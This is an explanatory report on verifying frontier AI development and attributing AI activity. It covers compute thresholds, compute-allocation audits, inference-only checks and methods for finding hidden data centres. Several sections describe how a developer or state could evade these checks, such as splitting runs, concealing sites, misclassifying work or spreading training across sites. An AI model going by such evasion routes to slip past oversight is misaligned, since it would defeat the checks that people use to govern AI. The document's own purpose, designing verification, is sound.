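# Verifying AI Development and Attributing AI Activity to Specific Actors

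## What is being checked, and who checks whom

Verification of AI development means checking claims about how companies and governments build and run advanced AI systems, without taking their word for it. Verifiers start from a set of computer chips and try to find out what their operator ran on them. Attribution means tracing something that an AI system made or did back to the people responsible. Both are hard because the party with the most information often has a motive to hide it.

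The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) The claims being checked could concern the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer ran, the results of those tests, or how the finished system is used. The brief also requires that the check not expose the developer's secrets or weaken the system's security, a condition that shapes nearly every method in the field. Without it, verification would be much easier, because the checking party could send in engineers to read everything.

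### Training, inference and the machines that run them

An AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. During training, software feeds trillions of words through the model, repeatedly measuring how far the output is from the desired one and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count as training because they change the weights. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a score determines which behaviour to strengthen.

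Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. The distinction between training and inference matters for rules because a government that wants to slow the arrival of stronger models will mostly want to limit training and leave ordinary commercial service alone. Inspectors will find the two hard to tell apart, since both run on the same chips and use largely the same arithmetic (multiplying big tables of numbers). Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because it is a form of training in which the model must use inference to generate the attempts that are then scored.

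These chips are processors with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a widely used example, can do about 10^15 floating-point operations a second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it needs. Developers mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with fast cables, so that many thousands of chips can share one workload (any job that runs on the chips). A data centre is the building that houses the equipment and supplies its electricity and cooling. "Compute" is shorthand for this kind of computing power.

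### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that operates the chips and claims to follow a rule. The verifier checks the claim without trusting the prover. A company might be the prover and its regulator the verifier. Under an agreement between two rival states, each state would be both prover and verifier.

A prover might claim that a given set of chips does only inference, that the model running on those chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. These examples come from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment and so benefits from demand for it. Each claim needs different evidence. To check that chips do only inference, a verifier needs to recognise a kind of activity and may not need to know which model is running. To check a model's identity,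 the verifier has to tie the outputs to one exact set of weights. A training run may last months, so to check its code and data the verifier needs a record that the prover could not have rewritten afterwards. Amodo says engineers need guidance from companies and governments on which claims to prioritise, since some tools work for only one claim.

Verification is difficult mainly because the prover owns the building, the machines and the logs, so a useful check has to rely on evidence the prover cannot easily fake. The UN board lists four routes: audits by people, software that leaves audit trails, hardware that attests to what it did, and legal protection for employees who report what they saw.

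Honest provers also have reasons to resist verification. The board calls this a transparency-security tradeoff, because even basic facts such as a chip cluster's location or size can reveal strategically sensitive information. Amodo proposes agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while the weights, customer data and unrelated infrastructure stay hidden. How far this is possible on real equipment must be assessed separately for each method.

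### Why computation is the usual handle

The most direct approach would be to examine the model itself to see what it can do and would tend to do. The UN board judges that the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for this, at least when the aim is to convince another party. Attention therefore turns to the data, algorithms and compute that go into a model.

Data and algorithms make poor handles. People can copy them at almost no cost, and a copy leaves no gap where the original was. The same goes for a finished model, whose weights fit on a few ordinary drives. Chips are different, and the board gives five arguments for building verification on them:

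- Frontier developers cannot do without them. The compute for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which works out at about a millionfold increase.
- Large clusters are physically conspicuous.
- A supplier can withhold a chip, which ties checking to enforcement.
- An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Few companies can make or use them at this scale. A single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

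The last of these probably matters most in practice, because a verification scheme that needs the cooperation of a handful of manufacturers and cloud companies is at least conceivable. The board sketches one in which a developer notifies its government before a very large training run and the cloud provider confirms the notice before granting access, much as airlines already check passenger lists and banks check identities. The board also notes a weakness in schemes that rely on where chips are or where they were shipped, which is that a developer can escape them by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

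Compute matters even for rules that don't mention it, as Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). If a rule requires companies to wait before using a new model for their own research, a company can cheat by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same method defeats almost any other restriction on the inputs to AI research, short of switching the chips off. Lifland therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Although Lifland gives the post a medium confidence rating, its central point seems right. It implies that even perfect monitoring of every declared chip would achieve little if the prover has a large undeclared stock.

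### A worked example: 10^26 operations

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that US lawmakers have used as a threshold, on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. The cluster then does

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

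Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^19 gives 2.5 million seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 29 days.

The same sum works for other clusters:

| H100 chips | Utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 40% | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 40% | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 40% | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 40% | about 8 years |

The top row is an upper bound that no real run attains, and that makes it valuable to a verifier. Someone who knows only the number of chips, their type and the dates can say that this cluster could not have finished such a run in a week, without seeing a line of code. (The bound depends on the arithmetic. With less precise numbers an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second, and the minimum time halves.)

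The 10,000-chip row shows that a prover who secretly diverts a tenth of the big cluster can reach the same total in under ten months, so a verifier who checks only most of the chips, or checks only once, could miss it. The calculation also shows only what the chips could have done. A cluster that spent those 29 days answering customers' questions would have the same chip count and dates, so much of the technical work goes into telling workloads apart. A FLOP total also doesn't measure danger directly, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation.

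### Why attribution is a separate problem

A verifier begins with a known operator who has made a claim, while an investigator may begin with a forged video, a break-in on a company's network, a new model whose answers look suspiciously like a competitor's, or damage done by an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as running code or sending messages) whose owner has not come forward. In these cases the suspect has made no promises, has kept no records for others to check, and may well have deleted any that existed. The useful evidence is often held by third parties, such as the AI company that served the model, the cloud provider that rented out the server, or the victim.

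Counting chips barely helps here. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word) it produces. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would need about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens, more than enough for a long hacking session. One H100 at full speed could do that in about 200 seconds, and the training run above used about 500 million times as many operations.

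The investigator also has to establish separately whether AI was involved, which model it was, who ran that copy of it, and on whose behalf. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models in use in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Proof that a Chinese model was used in an attack would identify the developer but not the attacker, because anyone in any country can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't monitor it. Investigators therefore usually attribute AI activity with a stated degree of confidence. A verifier can write into an agreement that refusing to produce evidence counts against the prover, but an investigator seldom has that option.

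### The setting in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research carried out by AI. The technology site Notebookcheck lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and stresses that the statement does not call for a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies. The signatories say that the tools for a slowdown do not yet exist, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and current engineering work supports this. Amodo describes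 its system as a pilot on a single rack of chips, and a startup, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres switch back on.

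The United States and China have made a little diplomatic progress, but on incident alerts rather than verification. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents grave enough to count as national security events, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later both governments said that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel will depend on attribution, because a government can warn of an incident involving its country's models only if someone has worked out whose models they were. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert,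 as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that pledge will work, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, no agreement between the two countries uses the verification tools that the July statement asks for. The United States does have its own rules that need checking. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the summit the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

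## Writing a rule that can be checked

Before anyone can use a verification tool, the two sides have to agree on a rule that evidence could show to be broken. Policy aims rarely come in that form. For example, nobody can inspect a data centre for compliance with "don't build dangerous AI". Drafters have to choose a measurable proxy for the danger, state which chips and dates the rule covers, define any terms the sides might read differently, and list the evidence the prover must hand over.

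*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, gives the example of states that might want powerful models to be widely used only after someone has judged their risks to international security manageable. A checkable version of this rule requires specific tests of how much a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and forbids large-scale deployment until any unmanageable risk has been dealt with. An inspector can then ask which model was tested, when, and what it scored.

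A checkable rule captures only part of the goal behind it. Even solid proof that a training run stayed under some number of operations does not show that the number was the right limit, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite nuclear non-proliferation rules as a precedent for counting a refusal to cooperate against the prover, and add that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

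### Four claims and their evidence

Each claim below sets a limit, so one solid counterexample refutes it. Confirming a claim is much harder, because the verifier needs a complete account of what the chips did.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Records or measurements of one larger run | A count of all large clusters and an account of their work |
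| These chips do only inference | Any change to a model's weights on them | Recorded outputs that match on rechecking, with no unexplained capacity |
| Only approved models run here | An output that no approved model could have produced | Outputs that match the approved weights, with no unexplained capacity |
| At most 15% of compute goes to capabilities research | Enough mislabelled or hidden work to pass 15% | A full log, an agreed definition and a count of all chips |

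The compute threshold looks simplest because it is a single number, but the sides still have to agree on how to count. They need to decide whether later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to the original run's total, and whether operations that the chips repeat count again. Otherwise, a developer could stop just below the limit, start again from the saved weights, and truthfully say that neither run crossed it.

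An inference-only claim covers a named set of chips, and the verifier doesn't need to know how capable the model is. Rerunning a random sample of recorded outputs can show that the recorded work was genuine, but not that the prover recorded everything. If customers' requests account for 70% of what 10,000 chips could have done, the verifier still needs a reason to believe that the remaining capacity, equivalent to 3,000 chips, sat idle.

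When a model is approved, the developer can hand over a commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of the weights. The commitment ties later outputs to the model that passed the tests, though it doesn't improve the tests themselves. Altering even one weight changes the fingerprint, as any fine-tuning does, so the rule also has to specify which updates need new approval.

The share of compute that goes to capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) is the hardest of the four to define. No sensor can measure it, because it depends on what a job is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set two conditions for a usable definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow progress, even when companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts must mostly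 agree on how to classify a given job. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, as they point out, but then a company would gain nothing by moving compute to safety work or to customers. Their narrower definition errs on the side of counting harmless work as capabilities research, and it gives little weight to jobs that use little compute.

### Declared and undeclared work

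Baker and colleagues argue that, whichever rule the sides choose, much of the job is to find out which models, data and code the prover used and then run the agreed tests on them. They divide the job according to whether the prover has declared the work.

For declared work, the verifier has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced the way the prover says. It also has to confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires, such as a passing test score. The verifier needs both checks because a developer could be honest about how it trained a model and still misreport what the model can do.

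To check for undeclared work, the verifier has to account for all use of known data centres, and then establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Lifland splits the auditing of compute reports similarly, into checking the claimed allocation and ruling out uses the auditors can't see.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computations that use thousands of chips for several months, to spare smaller users intrusive checks. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, from chip features to whistleblowers. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that the parties being checked could evade the hardware-based layers until engineers make substantial progress.

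A newer paper sorts the methods differently. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, has twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere. It examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond roughly to people who inspect and audit, technical evidence that the other side can check for itself, and equipment in chips and data centres. Shih, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing.

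Oversight needs the least new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting US and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. This access would let an inspector test all four claims in the table. But it would also expose the secrets that most other designs try to protect, and a government that regards its companies' models as strategic assets may well refuse to allow it.

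### Does the threshold still catch frontier models?

Evidence from Anthropic has weakened the case for a 10^26 threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of the operations used had usually been too high. Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

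The number includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. backslashN calls this really bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Such agreements assume that verifiers can watch every cluster large enough to train a frontier model, which gets harder as the required size shrinks. If a frontier model needs 3 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could train it in 87 days, compared with 289 days for a run of 10^26. If better algorithms then cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten days.

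In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for exceptions, and that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

There is also a technical reason to limit the size of training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more as training gets larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, from its predecessor was equivalent to having about 6 times as much compute at 10^15 operations and about 28 times as much at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives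 about 91 times. If new methods behave the same way, a cap on compute also holds back part of the gain from better algorithms. However, Davidson doubts that this would slow AI-driven research much, and the argument supports having a cap but not the specific figure of 10^26.

The threshold is still very practical because a verifier can bound a run's size from chip counts and dates alone. It probably works better now as a trigger for notification and closer checks than as a line between safe and dangerous models. Drafters who want it to serve as that line will have to keep lowering it, and each cut will bring more and smaller clusters under inspection.

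Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first, largest stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and a developer could game it. For example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it is. They think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals.

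### Reporting how companies divide their compute

Another response to efficient training is to limit total research compute, whatever the size of each run. Lifland argues that delaying big runs while algorithm research continues would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump when training resumes, or that a rival could steal in the meantime.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In this model, a limit that cut R&D compute from 66% of a company's total to 15% would multiply the compute term by (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51, so progress would run at roughly half speed if labour stayed the same. The slowdown could be larger, because AI agents now do some of the labour and they need compute too. The exponents are a modelling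 choice, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its shares. The company would log every workload in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) and label it as R&D, inference for customers, internal inference or monitoring. Each entry would also record who ran the job, when, and on which type of chip. R&D entries would include the code and datasets used, while inference entries would include the model and whether its outputs were later used in training. Entries would be linked so that an auditor could trace an AI agent to the experiments it launched.

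The company would then convert usage of its different chips into a common unit, use both AI and people to sort the jobs, and estimate how much compute sat idle. In the paper's invented example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and 4% each to misuse detection and other research, while 7% sits idle. Another 2% serves customers but feeds back into training, which brings the capabilities total to 66%.

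Companies might publish these shares every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects they classed as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, to deter misreporting. Liability would still leave gaps, because the evasions that worry them most, such as using outside compute or misclassifying research, can work without explicit deception. They therefore recommend that each report explicitly state that the company does neither.

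They say the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could let auditors hold the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to deceive them. That figure is an estimate for a proposed audit, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reports 15% might be spending 21%. At a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 48 days at 40% utilisation. An audit could therefore confirm the broad division of compute and still miss a run that broke a threshold rule.

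In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by a year. They think this is probably not enough, and say they aren't very confident in any single detail. Anthropic has already begun part of the reporting. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it lists compute allocation as one of three measures it publishes about itself, and says it plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor them.

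### Inference first, or training as well?

People in the field disagree about where engineers should start. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. Its plan starts with inference-only verification and adds verified training later. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) cautions against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to that first step.

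Starting with inference is attractive because it is fast. Governments could pause training while chips that had passed the checks went on serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests crude measures that might suffice at first, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that no half-trained model survives. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around any one of these measures, if they could at all. Since the measures might take a year to install, governments could have two years to develop something better. But the author assumes no rapid AI-driven research, which is what the signatories of July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement were worried about.

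Lui accepts that inference checks are useful and doesn't argue for rushing into training verification, which is probably more demanding. But inference checks alone support only a ban on training at the monitored sites. Training checks would let some training continue within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOPs. A government with only the inference tools would have to choose between a ban and a limit it couldn't check, and a ban may be much harder to negotiate and sustain.

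Reinforcement learning further complicates the inference-first plan, because chips could pass an inference-only check while their outputs are used to train a model elsewhere. A verifier would have to control the outputs leaving the building as well as the computation inside it. This is a good reason to start work on training checks now, even if inference checks are ready sooner.

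## Finding undeclared data centres

Rules and inspections cover only the chips a verifier knows about. A government that wanted to cheat could put some of its chips in a building it never declared. The verifier therefore needs ways to find such buildings, ideally before a banned training run finishes.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspections need its permission, and automatic tracking or reporting needs chips with the right features built in. Baker and colleagues give satellite images only a supporting role and rely more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work.

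### How much power a hidden site would draw

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW by itself, and about 1.4 kW once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. A cluster of 100,000 therefore draws

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW.

A real site needs nearly the same power per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. The paper equates 300 MW with the use of 250,000 households, and the table applies the same ratio to smaller sites.

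| H100-class chips | Power | Households | Visibility from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 | Large enough for public analysts to track |
| 50,000 | 70 MW | 58,000 | Near the lower limit |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | Could pass for an ordinary industrial building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | Could fit inside an existing office or factory |

The 10,000-chip row is the worrying one, because a cluster of that size is still big enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

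### Satellite and thermal images

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, which must be removed from the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group uses this to measure sites for a public database. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the units could remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside.

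Epoch AI's power estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison. This range makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so computers drawing 140 MW would usually be estimated at between 100 and 196 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

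Repeated images also show when a site starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023 to June 2025, when analysts judged the first building operational. One clue was coloured smearing on the cooling fans, which appears when the blades are turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different times. At other buildings, the analysts checked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for parked cars. A verifier who noticed the clearing would have had about 20 months to ask questions before the first building was judged operational.

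Epoch AI estimates that the site has 170 MW of electrical power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, so a hidden cluster of these Huawei chips would need more power than an equally capable cluster of H100s, which would make it easier to spot.

Finding an unknown site is much harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI discovers data centres through company announcements, news stories, databases and social media as well as satellite images. For example, analysts searched Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centres there, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret site would not be announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite imagery poorly suited to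 identifying data centres whose locations are not already known. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing or urban buildings that lack the usual signs of a data centre.

Cost also limits blind searches. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging Inner Mongolia (about 1.2 million square kilometres) once would cost at least $18 million. Free images with ten-metre pixels can show cleared land but not cooling fans. Governments with their own satellites can probably do better, but they still have to decide which buildings to examine closely. Some data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard building, for example, has no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

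As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This figure is a poor guide to the chance of finding a secret site. It is lower because Epoch AI prioritises large sites and covers the United States better than other countries, and higher because owners had announced many of the sites it lists.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but a suspicious government is unlikely to let a rival fly drones over its sites. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state might build a data centre underground or conceal its cooling. Epoch AI's error figures come from sites that companies built in the open, so a verifier can't use them to estimate how often such concealment would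 work.

Images have a better record of revealing undeclared equipment at a known site. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

### Electricity, customs and financial records

A state could look for unexplained electricity use by obtaining grid data through espionage or by placing meters on the grid. Wasil and colleagues argue that the state could convert a reasonably accurate energy total into a rough number of computing operations, although coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

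National electricity totals are almost useless for finding undeclared data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at 2.5% of China's generation, which implies a total of about 1,200 GW. A hidden 140 MW site would add roughly 0.01%. The verifier needs figures for individual substations, where a new load of 140 MW would stand out and one of 1.4 MW probably wouldn't. A large load could still have an innocent explanation, such as a smelter, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in grid records at all.

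Customs records can show when a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, which gives inspectors a reason to ask where the rest went. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, although a buyer can use shell companies to hide them. Customs data are less useful when a country makes its own chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre whose finished chips would not need to cross a border.

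### Whistleblowers and interviews

Building a large data centre takes many people. About 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and most would have had some idea of what they were building. Insiders can also reveal things that no sensor can, such as the purpose of a training run or the existence of a second site.

Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness because it depends heavily on how many people know about a site and how loyal they are. As a rough example, if 1,000 people know about a site and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, compared with 5% if only 50 people know. Both figures could be much lower if the state chooses its most trusted staff and punishes the families of those who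 report.

Paying whistleblowers might help reveal undeclared data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million between them. But unlike an American investment banker, an engineer at a secret military site would probably have to flee the country before collecting a reward.

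A determined state might also stop its staff from contacting a verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to initiate contact. Interviewers can check accounts against each other for inconsistencies. This requires the suspected state to make its staff available, and its managers can still keep anyone who knows too much off the interview list.

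### Inspecting a suspect site

Remote evidence can show that a building is suspicious, but someone usually has to go inside to find out what it contains. The *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of more powerful AI, describes inspectors who count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. These inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology.

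The main obstacle is access. An agreement has to let inspectors visit places that the host says contain no AI chips, including some that the host has real military reasons to keep closed. It also has to set a deadline for granting access, because a host with several weeks' notice could remove the servers. Inspectors can visit only a small fraction of large buildings, so they depend on other methods to choose where to go. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan nuclear inspections.

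### Counting chips that have no known home

A verifier can also start from the chips instead of the buildings:

unexplained chips = chips produced or imported − chips declared − chips retired.

Analysts compare different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this for China.

Suppose that supplier records show a country acquiring 5 million H100-equivalents, with an uncertainty of 5%, or 250,000. Inspectors count 4.6 million at declared sites, give or take 46,000, and the country says it has retired 200,000, give or take 50,000. The unexplained remainder is 200,000. If the three errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

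√(250,000² + 46,000² + 50,000²) ≈ 259,000.

The country could therefore have anywhere from zero to about 460,000 hidden chips. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the supplier records. Cutting their error to 1% would narrow the range to between about 116,000 and 284,000, which would give the verifier good reason to think some chips were missing. The verifier would still have to account for chips that were in transit, broken or waiting in a warehouse, and smuggling makes the first number harder to estimate.

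This method works no matter how well the state hides its buildings, and it doesn't depend on power use. But it can't locate the missing chips, and it needs records from chipmakers, some of which belong to the country under suspicion.

### What several methods catch together

If five methods each have a 30% chance of catching a given site within a year, and they fail independently, the site has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of escaping all five, so together they have about an 83% chance of catching it. Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that each slice covers holes in the others.

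In practice, some methods will fail together. A small site can escape both satellites and electricity monitoring because it draws little power. A security service that vets the staff may also control the customs records. The table keeps every method's average at 30% and changes only how the failures are related.

| How the methods fail | Caught within one year | Caught within three years |
|---|---|---|
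| All five independently | 83% | 99.5% |
| Three always together, the other two independently | 66% | 96% |
| All five together, with a new chance each year | 30% | 66% |
| No method works on half the sites, and each catches 60% of the others | 49% | 50% |

The bottom row is the most troubling because the methods find the poorly hidden half quickly and never find the rest, however long the verifier waits. Baker and colleagues call their layers of evidence largely independent, but a verifier should test that before relying on a figure like 83%. The best test would be for a friendly state to hide a few real clusters and let analysts search for them. If every method misses the same clusters, adding more methods of that kind won't help much.

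### Training spread over many small sites

MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives a cheater a reason to split a training run among smaller ones. The sites then have to exchange updates over long distances, which makes training slower and more complicated. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would draw the same 140 MW in total, but only 1.4 MW per site.

The largest publicly known successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used AI chips in different places rather than consumer devices. The same post cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise secretly.

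A state that owns its data centres and the fibre between them could train a model across several sites much more easily than volunteers on the ordinary internet. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl, repeats a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The figure comes from the network's promoters, so it is weak evidence about frontier training. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly at single sites for two years, largely because data centres were growing fast enough. But companies were choosing for cost and convenience, and a government trying to hide a training run might accept a slower one.

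Spreading 100,000 chips across 100 sites makes satellites and electricity data much less useful for finding them. Chip accounting still works equally well, because the same number of chips is missing from the records wherever they are. Insiders also remain useful, and using more sites may even make discovery more likely. If each site independently has a 1% chance of being discovered in a year, there is a 63% chance that someone finds at least one. Inspectors would then have found only 1,000 chips and would still need to trace their connections to the other 99 sites. MIRI recommends that verifiers mainly track chips rather than data centres. This seems right to me as a priority, but not as a reason to stop looking for buildings, which remain the easiest way to catch the largest violations.

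### Could a covert project win?

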